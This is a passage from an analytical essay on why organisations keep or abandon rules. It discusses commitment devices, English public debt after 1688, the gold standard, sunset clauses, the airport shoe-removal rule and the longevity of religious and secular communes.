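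A rival's success can also lead the paper to abandon the rule, even if δ stays at 0.9. Suppose a competing paper takes the carmaker's money and prospers. If other advertisers then raise their bids to 10 million, the offer exceeds the threshold of 9 million. If instead readers notice that the rival's reporting seems no worse, and the benefit of being trusted falls from 1 million a year to 0.6 million, the threshold drops to 5.4 million and the old offer of 6 million is enough.

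A chief executive who looks only five years ahead counts five terms of the sum, which come to 3.7 million. If readers would discover a secret breach only half the time, the expected loss falls from 9 million to 4.5 million. A commitment device adds a penalty to the right-hand side of the condition. At δ = 0.8, a penalty of 5 million raises the threshold from 4 million to 9 million.

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, give examples of rulers who stopped finding a reputation for repayment worth keeping. Medieval states mostly honoured their debts, but repudiated them when another, more plentiful source of money appeared. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France did the same to the Templars in similar circumstances. In the formula, b had fallen.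 War lowered δ instead, because a king who may lose his throne cares little about borrowing in ten years' time.

### Five devices

If a foundation owns the newspaper, no buyer can take control and drop the rule, and no outside shareholder can demand the advertising money as dividends. The trustees are the people most able to undo this arrangement, because they can appoint an editor who reads the rule loosely or ask a court to vary the deed. A court can also enforce the deed, but only if someone with the legal right to sue brings a case, and readers usually have no such right. The drawback is that the paper cannot raise capital by selling a controlling stake. Foundation-owned firms are common enough that a later section examines their record.

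A charter with a hard amendment rule lets an organisation's members change its rules, but makes doing so slow or difficult. Elster's survey of constitutions describes various obstacles. In Norway, one parliament must propose an amendment and another must adopt it, while in Sweden two successive parliaments must pass it. One route in Bulgaria requires the support of three-quarters of all members in three votes on three different days. Drafters can easily leave the protection itself open to amendment. The German and Romanian constitutions, for example, list provisions that nobody may amend, but do not include the list itself among them. Canada closed this gap by requiring a unanimous decision to change its amendment procedure. In a company, the shareholders who vote on charter amendments are often the people who would profit from them. A minority shareholder or a court can usually enforce the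 procedure, but it harms everyone when it holds up an urgent and sensible change.

With an outside veto, the organisation needs somebody else's consent to break the rule. The organisation and the veto-holder can still agree to undo the rule, which is the weakness Schelling found in the bet. The veto-holder may sell consent, or use the veto to extract something unrelated. A veto-holder with similar vetoes over many organisations has more to lose by giving in. The veto-holder also has to know what the organisation is doing, so the arrangement usually requires audits. It can, however, protect the people it binds. Schelling mentions lorries with signs saying that the driver does not control the lock and alarm, and a Yale rule that instructors could not alter a grade once it was recorded. Nobody gains by threatening a driver who cannot open the lorry, and an advertiser has little reason to press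 an editor who has no power to agree.

A public bright line is a simple rule that outsiders can see the organisation break. Schelling argues that commitments usually have to be qualitative, because it is hard to defend one number over a nearby one. "No advertising from companies we report on" is easier to hold than a limit of 4% of revenue, which invites a request for 4.5%. Management can abandon the rule at any time, but readers, staff and rival newspapers enforce it without going to court, by leaving or protesting. The newspaper's reputation is at stake only if people learn both what it promised and what it did. Clever argument also weakens such rules. Schelling describes how one side in a negotiation may help the other find an interpretation under which a concession breaks no promise. A newspaper can leave less room for interpretation by making its rule cruder, but then it will also turn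 away harmless advertisements.

A law binds competitors as well. If no paper may take such advertising, no rival can prosper by taking it, and c stays low for everyone. Only a legislature can undo the law, though the industry may lobby for repeal. The state pays for inspectors and courts. But a founder can't pass a law herself, and must persuade people who may not share her reasons. A contract is the nearest thing she can arrange herself, and the other party can release her from it.

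### English borrowing after 1688

North and Weingast's main case is a government that learned to keep its promises to lenders. The Stuart kings, who ruled England for most of the seventeenth century, often forced their subjects to lend them money. In 1617 James I raised about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. When the year ended he paid the interest, refused to return the principal and demanded a renewal. The Crown then paid no interest for several years, cut the rate to 8% in 1624 and repaid the principal only in 1628. Lenders could expect little help from the courts, because the Crown paid the judges and dismissed chief justices who ruled against it.

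In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament's supporters removed James II and gave the throne to William and Mary. From then on the Crown needed Parliament's assent to change the terms of a loan, and it could no longer dismiss judges at will. For each new long-term loan, Parliament earmarked a new tax to pay the interest. The Bank of England, founded in 1694 to manage a large loan, could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent, and would have had to stop its own payments if the government stopped paying it. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on the government's long-term loans was 14% in 1693, between 6% and 8% at the end of the decade, and 3% in the 1730s.

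This evidence supports the second position because North and Weingast don't credit anyone with better values. They write that Parliament's motives were "no more lofty than those of the Crown". Parliament represented people with wealth to lose, and it offered the king enough tax revenue to remove most of his reason for defaulting. The arrangement had also lasted about a generation by the time of the 3% loans. But North and Weingast accept that the ideas sweeping England at the time helped bring about the change, and they largely set aside religious conflict, so self-interest may not fully explain it.

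Later economic historians have disputed the evidence from interest rates. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, find that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars and instability. British rates moved together with Dutch ones, which suggests that factors common to European lending explain part of the fall. Britain also didn't borrow more cheaply than European states that protected property less well. Sussman and Yafeh conclude that financial markets don't reward institutional reforms in the short run. Their findings remove much of the support that North and Weingast drew from interest rates, although the government still borrowed far more than any Stuart king had managed to.

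Murrell (2009), in *Design and Evolution in Institutional Development*, goes further, arguing that the English Bill of Rights of 1689 was insignificant. He contrasts North and Weingast's view that the settlement was deliberately designed with the economist Friedrich Hayek's view that the changes of the late seventeenth century only summed up earlier developments. This criticism weakens the second position more than the dispute over rates does. If the settlement wrote down limits that most powerful people already accepted, its success does not show that commitment devices can bind people who would rather be free of them. Koyama (2026), in *Political and Institutional Development in England*, still treats eighteenth-century England as exceptional in Europe for combining a capable state with strong limits on its rulers, but this is compatible with either explanation.

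Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, defends the revolution's importance but points to a different device. Earlier kings had received the customs revenue for life. Parliament gave it to William for six months, then another six months, then one year, then four, then five. To measure the change, Cox takes the income T that Parliament could end in n years, discounts it at a yearly rate r, and divides by the monarch's total income, where P is the permanent part:

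T(1 + r)⁻ⁿ/(P + T).

With r at 10%, the result is about 7% for James II and 69% for William and Mary. Tax receipts averaged £1.53 million a year between 1665 and 1685, then more than doubled by 1695 and tripled by 1700. Cox attributes the increase to Parliament's greater willingness to grant money that it could soon withdraw. War with France also gave Parliament a reason to pay, so the rise in revenue does not isolate the effect of the device.

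Cox's device is a grant that expires, so the king has to come back and ask for more. Nobody has to notice a breach, prove it and act, as they would to enforce a ban on misusing money. An organisation could copy this by having its foundation release each year's budget only after an outside auditor has confirmed that the rule is intact. The money would then stop even if the foundation were too lazy or timid to act.

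### The gold standard and its escape clause

Under the gold standard, a government promised to exchange its currency for a fixed weight of gold. The promise prevented it from printing money freely to reduce the real value of its debts. Bordo and Kydland (1990), in *The gold standard as a rule*, describe the system before 1914 as a commitment device with an escape clause. England, and to a lesser extent the United States, could suspend the promise during a war, on the understanding that it would restore the original price of gold afterwards. Britain suspended it in 1797 during its wars with France and restored the old price in 1821. The United States suspended it during the Civil War and restored the old price in 1879.

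Under the repeated-game condition, with b = 1 and δ = 0.9, a government keeps the promise while the gain from breaking it is below 9. Suppose the gain is 3 in peacetime and 15 in war. Without such a clause, the first major war ends the rule and the trust that went with it. With one, the government can suspend payment in gold and keep most of its reputation, provided that lenders believe it will return to the old price. They will believe this only if they can see that the emergency is real and that the government did not create it. War meets those conditions fairly well. A clause covering "difficult trading conditions" would not, because a government could invoke it in any bad year.

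Returning to the old gold price was costly because wartime prices had to fall first, and that cost made the promise to return credible. But Bordo and Kydland also find that other countries often treated the gold standard more as a desirable goal than as a working rule. The same rule bound some governments much more tightly than others, which counts against the view that its design alone makes governments comply.

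The First World War disrupted the system, but *Bretton Woods and Its Precursors* (Giovannini, 1993) records a general return afterwards. Britain went back at the pre-war price in 1925, and France followed in 1928 with a franc worth about a fifth of its pre-war value in gold. Britain left again in 1931, during a slump rather than a war, and never restored the old price. The United States raised its own price of gold from $20.67 to $35 an ounce in 1934. The economic cost of staying had risen with unemployment, and each departure made leaving seem more normal to the remaining countries. The clause had provided for a temporary emergency with an obvious end, so it didn't help once governments stopped believing that the old price was worth returning to.

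### Who can untie the ropes

Every commitment device depends on people who could dismantle it but don't. Trustees can go to court to change a deed, and legislators can repeal a law. Elster notes that when India's supreme court struck down laws as unconstitutional, parliament regularly responded by amending the constitution. Even a clause that nobody may lawfully amend cannot prevent people from acting outside the constitution. If those people hold back because they respect the rule, then the rule survives because of that respect, and the first position was right.

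In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, the political economist Krzysztof Pelc (2026) asks a question he also puts to his students, which is how the shipmates know whether to trust the Ulysses who gave the order or the one now countermanding it. Whatever they think of his judgment, they have their own reason to leave him tied up, since they will drown with him if he steers for the singing. North and Weingast call such an arrangement self-enforcing. Each party with the power to break it does better by keeping it, so no one else has to enforce it. The English Crown kept to the settlement partly because Parliament's side had already dethroned two kings, Charles I and James II. Luck also mattered, as North and Weingast think that England might have gone the way of France and Spain if the Crown had controlled a standing army.

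Self-enforcement also depends on people agreeing about what counts as a breach. Cox reports a later argument by Weingast that the revolution mattered less for its new rules than for coordinating support for old ones. A thousand merchants who resist a king together may win where one would fail, but they need a signal that all of them recognise, which a clear public rule can provide.

The more modest reply to the objection is that a device can work even if it can be dismantled, because delay and publicity are often enough to protect it. Schelling borrows the journalist Walter Lippmann's comparison of such protections to a jewellery shop's plate-glass window, which anyone can break easily but not quietly. Suppose the newspaper's managers have δ = 0.8, so their threshold is 4 million, and they want to accept an offer of 6 million. The charter requires them to announce the change and wait two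 years. Readers leave when they hear the announcement, so the loss still counts as 4 million. A payment of 6 million that arrives in two years counts today as only 0.8² × 6, or 3.84 million, so the managers keep the rule. Delay alone would not have helped, because it would have postponed the loss along with the gain. If the offer were 10 million, the charter would need to require a five-year wait.

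Waiting also gives other people time to intervene. Norway's procedure puts an election between the proposal and the vote, so a majority that wants to break a rule must still be a majority after the voters have heard about it. Very long delays are dangerous in their own way. Alexis de Tocqueville, who helped to draft the French constitution of 1848, thought it safer to make orderly change easy. He compared the French to lunatics who should not be tied up, in case the restraint enraged them.

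Delay and publicity work best against a passing temptation. If the advertisers' offer is still there after five years, and readers have stopped caring, the managers will announce the change, wait and take the money. A device can also weaken while it formally stays in force. The settlement relied on both the Crown and Parliament. Nobody repealed it, but according to North and Weingast, the Crown lost so much power in the later eighteenth century that it could no longer restrain Parliament.

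## The case for ending a rule when its reason ends

The political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen (2010) use the word drift for the kind of change the English settlement underwent in the later eighteenth century. The text of a rule stays the same, but its effect changes because conditions have changed and nobody has adjusted it. They distinguish drift from conversion, in which people turn an old rule to a new purpose. The newspaper's ban on advertising from companies it reports on would drift if those companies began sponsoring its conferences, which the ban doesn't mention. Managers would convert the ban if they began citing it to turn away any advertiser they disliked.

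The third position, that a rule should end when its reason ends, needs defending because rules do not always disappear when their reasons do. In 1965 the American sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe observed that organisations keep the marks of their founding period long afterwards, which later writers call imprinting. He suggested that the original form may still be the most efficient, or that tradition, vested interests and ideology may protect it. The organisation may also not face enough competition for a worse form to put it at a disadvantage. A rule's age is therefore weak evidence of its merit where competition is weak, as it is for a government agency.

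John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977) explained how an organisation can keep a rule without letting it affect the work. Organisations adopt many formal rules because legislators, professions and the public expect them, and they gain trust and money by having these rules, whether or not the rules improve anything. When such a rule gets in the way, the organisation decouples it from the work. Managers display the rule but let staff do what the job needs and avoid inspecting them closely. For example, a factory might require a signed risk form before every job, while its fitters sign a week's forms on Monday morning. Few people will bother to repeal a rule that nobody follows, so a count of lasting constraints based on rule books will include rules that no longer constrain anyone.

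### Safety clutter

In 2018 the workplace safety researchers Drew Rae, David Provan, David Weber and Sidney Dekker named one large class of useless rules "safety clutter". A position paper from RMIT, an Australian university, quotes their definition, which covers "procedures, documents, roles and activities performed in the name of safety" that add nothing to the safety of the work itself. Clutter builds up through duplication, as when two departments each require a form about the same ladder, through generalisation, when managers extend a rule for one dangerous job to every job, and through over-specification, when a procedure fixes details that make no difference. Rae and his colleagues think all three happen because people find it easier to add a safety activity than to remove one, and get more chances to add one.

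Clutter takes up time, can prevent useful changes, makes workers cynical and leads to what Rae and his colleagues call surface compliance. A fitter who signs ten meaningless forms a day may well sign the eleventh the same way, even if it concerns a live cable. If so, keeping a rule that has lost its reason weakens the rules that still have one, and an organisation that wants people to revere a few rules has a reason to remove the rest.

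*Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026), published by the Australian safety association AIHS, describes the same pattern on building sites. Some practices rested on assumptions that the evidence didn't support, such as that the overall injury rate is a guide to the risk of serious injury. Others had continued by habit long after the original conditions changed. One safety coordinator said of an outdated policy, "It is still there, but it does not match what we actually do now." After a serious accident, companies often imposed blanket requirements, even on work that didn't carry the same risk.

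### Shoes at the airport

In December 2001 a British man, Richard Reid, tried to light explosives hidden in his shoes on a flight from Paris to Miami. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, did not require everyone to take their shoes off until August 2006, according to the libertarian magazine Reason. A week earlier the agency was still advising passengers that they didn't need to remove them, according to the magazine The Dispatch. Few other countries copied the rule. Even Israel, which spends heavily on airport security, let passengers keep their shoes on.

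By 2011 the secretary of homeland security, Janet Napolitano, expected new scanners to make the rule unnecessary "in the months and years ahead". John Pistole, then head of the TSA, conceded that only ticket prices drew more complaints. He defended the rule by saying that over 5.5 billion people had travelled since Reid's attempt without a single shoe bomb, which he credited to the removal of shoes. His count began in 2001, so it included nearly five years before the rule was compulsory. He also left out the comparison with airports abroad. From 2013, Americans could keep their shoes on by joining PreCheck, a scheme for pre-approved travellers costing about $78 for five years (Axios, *TSA's shoe removal rule gets the boot*, 2025).

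The Dispatch estimated the rule's cost by assuming that passengers removed their shoes on 900 million trips in 2024 and lost 5 to 10 minutes each time. The midpoint comes to 112.5 million hours, worth $5.3 billion at the average American's hourly pay or $3.4 billion at a common valuation of leisure. The average of those two figures, applied to each of 19 years, gives about $83 billion. The author calls this napkin maths, and his figure for the time lost per trip is probably too high, because he based it partly on the seven minutes that PreCheck saves, and PreCheck members also keep their belts on and their laptops packed. The economist Bryan Caplan, quoted in Reason, estimated that the rule took up almost 30,000 years of life in total. That is about one minute for each of the 16.4 billion travellers in The Dispatch's count, but the total time would still be worth roughly $8 billion to $12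 billion at the same hourly values.

The rule survived partly because removing it would have looked bad. Reason describes a ratchet in which officials who drop even a doubtful safeguard appear to be risking public safety. Holden Karnofsky of the AI developer Anthropic has made a related complaint about "sacred cows". The Dispatch adds that a federal agency must follow the same slow procedure to repeal a regulation as to make one, and that people who profit from a rule will lobby to keep it.

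Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, ended the requirement to remove shoes at airport screening on 8 July 2025. In *DHS to End 'Shoes-Off' Travel Policy* (2025), TSA promised more hospitality and shorter waits. In Michigan Public's *Shoes off at the airport?* (2025), Noem credits newer technology and several layers of screening with making the rule unnecessary. Ali (2025), in *Homeland Security ends mandatory shoe removal at airport screening*, reported her statement that the department had evaluated the equipment at each airport. The magazine *Reason* doubted her explanation because the department didn't expect to start testing dedicated shoe scanners until the last quarter of the 2027 fiscal year. It argued that the rule had never made much sense and that Noem did not want to admit it.

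The department's inspector general then suggested that the rule had been useful. His staff tried to smuggle simulated weapons past screeners, and according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, they questioned whether the rule had ended before the machines could detect threats in footwear. He sent Noem an urgent letter in August 2025 and issued his report on 1 November. The department had restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership, and by March 2026 the TSA had not formally responded. In April, Senator Tammy Duckworth demanded that the TSA restore the rule, according to WTOP News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its 'shoes-on' policy* (2026). The department disputes the inspector general's claims, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. Passengers were still keeping their shoes on in September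 2026.

Noem, Reason and the inspector general thus disagree about what kind of rule this was. Noem held that it had been a sensible precaution until new equipment made it unnecessary, while Reason held that it was never sensible. The inspector general's tests suggest that its purpose still mattered and that nothing had replaced it. The tests measured whether a bomb could get through, not whether anyone would try to bring one, and the experience of other countries gives some reason to doubt that anyone would. But the government could have run the tests before it ended the rule in July 2025, rather than afterwards.

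### The rights of the living

Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, later Louis XVI's finance minister, made the general argument for ending such rules in 1757. His *Foundation* is about funds that a founder sets aside forever for a chosen purpose. Turgot argues against both of the other positions, that conviction or enforcement can keep a foundation to its purpose. He says people lose their conviction over time because zeal doesn't pass from one age to the next. A first-time visitor to a hospital ward feels horror and pity, while the staff hand out food and medicine mechanically and chat as patients groan. He also doubts enforcement, because inspectors are as prone to idleness and greed as the people they inspect, and would need inspectors themselves.

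Turgot then argues that even if the founder's precautions succeed, the result is bad, because society's needs change while the foundation doesn't. Europe was "still covered with leper hospitals", he writes, although leprosy had almost vanished. He says foundations outlast their usefulness because some people profit from them, because the formalities of closing them are slow, and because everyone is slow to notice that they are useless. Foundations can also drift from their purpose. When inflation shrinks a hospital's income, he writes, the hospital cuts beds but keeps paying its chaplains.

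Turgot wanted the state to redirect old foundations or abolish them. He argues that private bodies exist because society made them, and "ought not to exist a moment after they have ceased to be useful". For local and temporary needs he preferred voluntary subscriptions, which stop when the need ends or the managers misuse the money. The English Parliament's short grants to William III worked in a similar way. According to *Turgot, the Fondations and the question of social needs*, public utility was his only test. But the state would apply that test, and it may want the foundations' money. In November 1789 France's National Assembly, which had inherited the monarchy's debts, put the property of the Church at the nation's disposal.

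Two months earlier, Thomas Jefferson had written from Paris to James Madison that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", usufruct being the right to use something without owning it. He calculated from mortality tables that half of all living adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. By then most living adults would have had no say in the laws, so he concluded that every law and constitution should expire after 19 years. He applied the same principle to land that people long dead had given to churches, hospitals and colleges. He foresaw the objection that the living can repeal laws they dislike, and answered that a power of repeal is not equivalent, because factions and bribery obstruct assemblies and a majority can't always get its way.

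Madison replied in 1790 that the dead also leave improvements, and that those who benefit from them may fairly inherit obligations. He feared that regular expiry would make property insecure, and that a government revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age. His last point supports the first position, because it implies that a government needs people to have an unexamined attachment to old rules.

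In his essay *Corporation and Church Property* (1833), John Stuart Mill took a position between Turgot's and the founders'. He held that endowments are national property, which the government may and should control. But he rejected using them to pay off the national debt, and wanted a source of money for education that didn't depend on market demand. On his view, the founder's detailed instructions can lapse while the public keeps the benefit of the gift.

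### Redirecting a gift, and setting an expiry date

If a charity's purpose has become impossible or impracticable, courts in England and the United States may direct its money to a purpose close to the original. This doctrine is called cy-près, from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible". American courts have traditionally also asked whether the donor had a general charitable aim or cared only about the purpose that failed.

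Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left $10,000 to create public sentiment that would end slavery in the United States, and $2,000 to help fugitive slaves. By the time his will came before the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts, the Thirteenth Amendment had abolished slavery, so his relatives could argue that both gifts had failed. The court held in *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867) that they had not. It directed the $10,000 to the education of freed slaves in the South, and the $2,000 to poor Black people in and around Boston, with preference for those who had escaped from slavery.

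Whether a reason has ended often depends on how broadly someone states it. Jackson's trustees had disagreed about whether his purpose was complete. William Lloyd Garrison thought it was and wanted to pay for schools. Wendell Phillips thought the abolitionists' work was unfinished and wanted to support a newspaper campaigning for Black men's right to vote. The court could see that slavery had legally ended, but that alone didn't settle what Jackson had been trying to achieve.

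Cy-près also does not generally allow money to be redirected just because there is a better use for it. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil shares to help the needy and other good causes in Marin County, one of the richest counties in California. A takeover raised the shares' value from about $10 million to more than $250 million, and the foundation in charge asked to spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby. In 1986 a court refused, because a gift's purpose can be inefficient without being impossible to carry out. In 1999 a court similarly refused a request from the trustees of the Hershey school in Pennsylvania. This caution is reasonable, since few donors would trust a fund that a court could redirect whenever it found a worthier cause.

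A sunset clause makes a rule lapse on a fixed date unless someone renews it. The US ban on many semi-automatic weapons, passed in 1994 for ten years, ended in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. A law without such a date can last a very long time. According to The Dispatch, the United States took almost a century to abolish its federal board of tea tasters, and another 27 years to remove the remaining rules. The Dispatch proposes that new regulations expire after a few years unless a thorough review supports them.

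A sunset clause changes what happens when a board cannot agree. Suppose a board of five needs three votes to act. Two members want to keep a rule, two want to drop it, and the fifth never attends. An ordinary rule stays because only two members vote to repeal it, while a rule with a sunset clause lapses because only two vote to renew it. This addresses Jefferson's complaint about repeal, but it also means that good rules can lapse through neglect. If a rule comes up for renewal every five years and has a 90% chance of being renewed each time, it has only a 53% chance of getting through all six renewals in thirty years. Renewal can also become a formality, in which case the clause makes little difference.

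### Forgotten reasons

G. K. Chesterton gave the best-known reply to reformers in *The Thing* (1929). He imagines a reformer who wants to clear away a fence across a road because he can't see the use of it. A wiser reformer tells him to go away and think, and says he may be allowed to destroy the fence once he does see its use. Chesterton argues that whoever put the fence there presumably had some reason. His rule permits destroying the fence once that reason is known and turns out to be bad. Taken literally, though, it protects a fence forever if every record of its purpose has gone, so a workable version would have to limit how long the reformer must search.

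Chesterton's fence was built for a purpose, but Edmund Burke's argument in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) also covers customs that nobody designed. Burke thought each person's "private stock of reason" was small, and that people do better to draw on what nations have accumulated over centuries. He admired thinkers who looked for the wisdom hidden in an old prejudice instead of trying to discredit it. He also objected to the seizure of French Church property, arguing that statesmen cannot create a body like a monastery whenever they need one, so they should find a use for those they inherit.

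The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes such a custom in *The Secret of Our Success* (2016). Bitter cassava, a root crop, contains compounds that release cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, separate the fibre, starch and liquid, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for days before baking them. The work can take about a quarter of a woman's day. Boiling the roots without the other steps removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but leaves enough poison to cause nerve damage and other harm over years. A woman who skipped the later steps would save hours, feel well and see her family eat happily. If illness came a decade later, she would have little reason to connect it with the cooking.

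The Portuguese took cassava to West Africa in the early seventeenth century without the Amazonian methods of processing it. Henrich reports that cyanide poisoning from badly processed cassava was still a serious health problem in Africa hundreds of years later. He attributes the Amazonian methods to copying. People imitate families who do well, so practices that protect health spread even if nobody understands them. This argument defends a costly practice by its results, even though the people who follow it cannot see them.

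That defence depends on how a practice arose. Many families processed cassava over many generations, with variations, and those who did it badly suffered. The airport shoe rule came from one agency, which faced no rival and applied it almost everywhere in the country at once. No process of trial and copying had selected it, so its nineteen years in force are much weaker evidence of its worth than the age of the cassava method is. Most rules in a company handbook resemble the shoe rule, while a monastic rule that hundreds of houses have copied and adapted is closer to the cassava method.

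### Telling a dead reason from a forgotten one

Before judging a rule, a reformer can look for the document that introduced it and for any accident or lawsuit that came shortly before it. She can also compare people who follow the rule with people who don't. For example, she can compare how cassava is prepared in the Amazon and West Africa, or whether airports in different countries make passengers remove their shoes. She can then ask who would lose money or status if the rule ended. Turgot would expect the staff of an empty leper hospital to find reasons for keeping it open. But people can profit from a useful rule too, so their interest shows only that she should not rely on their word alone.

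Testing directly whether a rule is still needed is often cheap. The factory's managers leave a strip of land empty without knowing about the gas main. If building on it would be worth £250,000, but they see a 2% chance that something underneath would cause £20 million of damage, the expected loss is £400,000 and they should leave the land alone. But a £1,000 survey would tell them whether anything dangerous is there. With a 98% chance of finding nothing and building safely, the survey is worth about £244,000 after its cost. This is what Chesterton's advice means in practice, and it supports reformers as much as defenders of the rule, because managers who never investigate lose the value of the land.

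Where no test is available, a trial suspension may help, but only if harm would show up quickly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule costs 1 million a year and would otherwise last another twenty years, and that there is a 70% chance that its reason no longer applies. That chance gives an expected saving of 14 million from dropping the rule. If the reason still applies, dropping the rule causes 10 million of harm a year, less the 1 million saved, until somebody notices and restores it. Given the 30% chance of this, the expected loss is 2.7 million if they notice after one year, which makes the trial worthwhile, but 40.5 million if they notice after fifteen years, as a family eating badly processed cassava might. Keeping an unnecessary rule costs a little every year until someone ends it, whereas the loss from dropping a necessary one can be far larger. If the harm is a rare disaster,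 years can pass without one whether or not the rule was protecting anyone, so a trial may not show which mistake was made.

The third position gives no grounds for ending a rule whose reason still holds, even if the rule has become harder to keep, as the newspaper's has. The 14-day limit on research with human embryos is another such rule, since it hardly restricted scientists until they could keep embryos alive that long. To drop either rule, someone would have to argue that independence or respect for embryos matters less than what is now lost by keeping the rule, and people who hold those values sacred will refuse to make the comparison.

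## Do groups with sacred rules last longer? Communes, kibbutzim and monasteries

Some communities require members to give up private property, sex, alcohol or contact with outsiders, and historians have recorded when hundreds of these communities began and ended. These records allow a rough test of the three positions. If only non-instrumental reasons make a rule last, communities that hold their rules sacred should outlive those that impose similar burdens for practical reasons. If commitment devices are enough, belief should matter little once researchers account for what members would lose by leaving and who monitors them. The view that a rule should end with its reason implies nothing about which communities survive, but people who hold it would deny that lasting a long time is a sign of success.

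Rubin, Willis and Ludwig (2019), in *Measuring Success in Intentional Communities*, also object to treating longevity as success, and think researchers should ask instead whether a community achieves what its members set out to do. Their survey of 215 existing communities found that how a community makes decisions mattered most to its success, which is not surprising because they measured success by adding up 13 ratings of the community's decision-making. Longevity is a cruder measure, but nobody can inflate it in a questionnaire, and the causal claim is about longevity.

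### Communes in nineteenth-century America

In a 1972 book, the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter studied 30 nineteenth-century American communes. She counted a commune as successful if it lasted 25 years, a common sociological definition of a generation. The successful communes demanded more of their members, who might have to pool their income, worship together, or abstain from sex or alcohol. They were also all religious, although Kanter played this down.

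Larger samples show a similar gap. Bader, Mencken and Parker, in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, cite a 1973 study by Stephan and Stephan of 143 communes that operated between 1776 and 1900. Of the religious communes, 63% lasted ten years, compared with 17% of the secular ones. If the risk of closing was the same every year, it was about 4.5% a year for religious communes and 16% for secular ones, which is 3.6 times as high.

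In 2000 the anthropologist Richard Sosis compared 88 religious and 112 secular communes. *Does It Pay To Pray?* (Ruffle and Sosis, 2003) describes the religious communes as two to four times more likely to survive in every year of their lives. This makes sense if it means that the secular communes were two to four times as likely to close each year, and the ratio of 3.6 from the 2000 study falls within that range. It can't describe the chance of surviving, because a commune with an 84% chance of lasting the year can't become twice as likely to last it.

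Sosis explains the gap with costly signalling, a theory similar to Frank's argument that people gain by having feelings others can detect. Every commune has to stop its members from living off each other's work. Someone who cares little for the group will not give up meat and coffee or pray for hours a day to stay in it, so a member who does these things shows the others that they can rely on him. If this theory is right, communes that demand more should last longer.

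Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested this on 83 of the communes, 30 religious and 53 secular. They used historical accounts to record which of 22 costly requirements each commune imposed, including celibacy and giving up coffee. Religious communes with more requirements lasted longer, but secular ones did not. Costly signalling alone can't explain the difference, since giving up coffee is just as hard for an atheist. Sosis and Bressler therefore claimed support for only some aspects of the theory.

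This seems to fit the view that conviction makes costly rules work, since they help only groups that hold them sacred, but there are several reasons to be cautious.

Sosis and Bressler relied on secondary accounts and treated missing information as absence, so if no book mentioned a ban on coffee, they recorded that the commune had no such ban. Historians write more about a commune that lasted eighty years than about one that collapsed after two, so short-lived communes will seem to have had fewer rules than they did. This would produce a link between rules and long life even if the rules had no effect.

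Communes that last may also add rules over time. If every commune adopted a new rule every five years, one that closed in its third year would have only the rules it started with, while one that lasted fifty years would have ten more. Kanter's data had a similar fault, because she counted a commune as celibate if it had practised celibacy at any time in its history.

If these errors produced the link, it should appear among secular communes too. But at the closing rates in the Stephans' data, only one or two of the 53 secular communes would have lasted twenty years, compared with about twelve of the 30 religious ones. With so few long-lived secular communes, a link between their rules and their survival would be easy to miss.

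Religious communes also tended to have other bonds holding them together. When the sociologist John Hall re-examined Kanter's data in 1988, he found that a shared ethnic background was strongly related to commitment, as was belief in otherworldly powers. Many of the longest-lived communes began as sects that had emigrated from Europe together. A member who spoke only German may have stayed more because he had nowhere else to go than out of conviction.

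The comparison also doesn't separate non-instrumental from instrumental reasons. Many of the secular communes followed the socialist ideas of Robert Owen or Charles Fourier, and their founders presumably thought that sharing property was right as well as efficient. A religious member may obey a rule in order to be saved, which is an instrumental reason. The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge think religious communes last because their members expect the main reward after death, so a hard winter doesn't show that the commune has failed, whereas members who expect a better life on earth can see whether they are getting one. On this account, religious rules last because nobody can check their results, and any other untestable promise could protect a founder's rules in the same way.

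### Communes in the 1990s

Bader and colleagues tested whether something other than religion explained why religious communes lasted longer. They traced 454 communes from a 1995 directory to 2000, by which time 85 had disbanded. The survival rate was 86% for religious communes and 78% for the others. The researchers used a regression on the 233 communes with complete data to separate the effect of religion from those of size, age, land ownership and five other features. Communes that owned their land had about 2.5 times the odds of surviving, and each extra year of age raised the odds by about 8%. With the other features controlled for, religion had no statistically significant effect, and the researchers concluded that its apparent effect was either spurious or indirect.

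Their conclusion is stronger than their data support. The adjusted coefficient for religion was 0.395, which means that religious communes had about 1.5 times the odds of surviving. The unadjusted percentages give an odds ratio of about 1.8, so adjustment reduced the estimate somewhat but left it positive. With perhaps forty or fifty closures among the 233 communes, the study was too small to distinguish a moderate effect from none. Adjusting for age may also hide part of religion's effect. The religious communes were about three and a half years older on average, and if religion had helped them survive until 1995, the regression would count that help as an effect of age.

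The effect of land ownership gives more support to the view that commitment devices help communes last. A landlord can evict a commune or raise its rent, and a member who owns the land can sell it after a quarrel. Common ownership prevents both. Only 37% of the religious communes owned their land, compared with nearly 58% of the others, so most religious groups were surviving without the protection that seemed to matter most. But Bader and colleagues suggest that owning land may simply be a sign of financial health.

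The survey covered only five years, so it provides little evidence about rules that outlast the people who made them. The directory also left out traditional monasteries and the colonies of the Hutterites, a Protestant sect that holds property in common. These are among the longest-lasting communities in the world, so omitting them probably makes religion look less important than it is.

### Whether sacrifice creates trust

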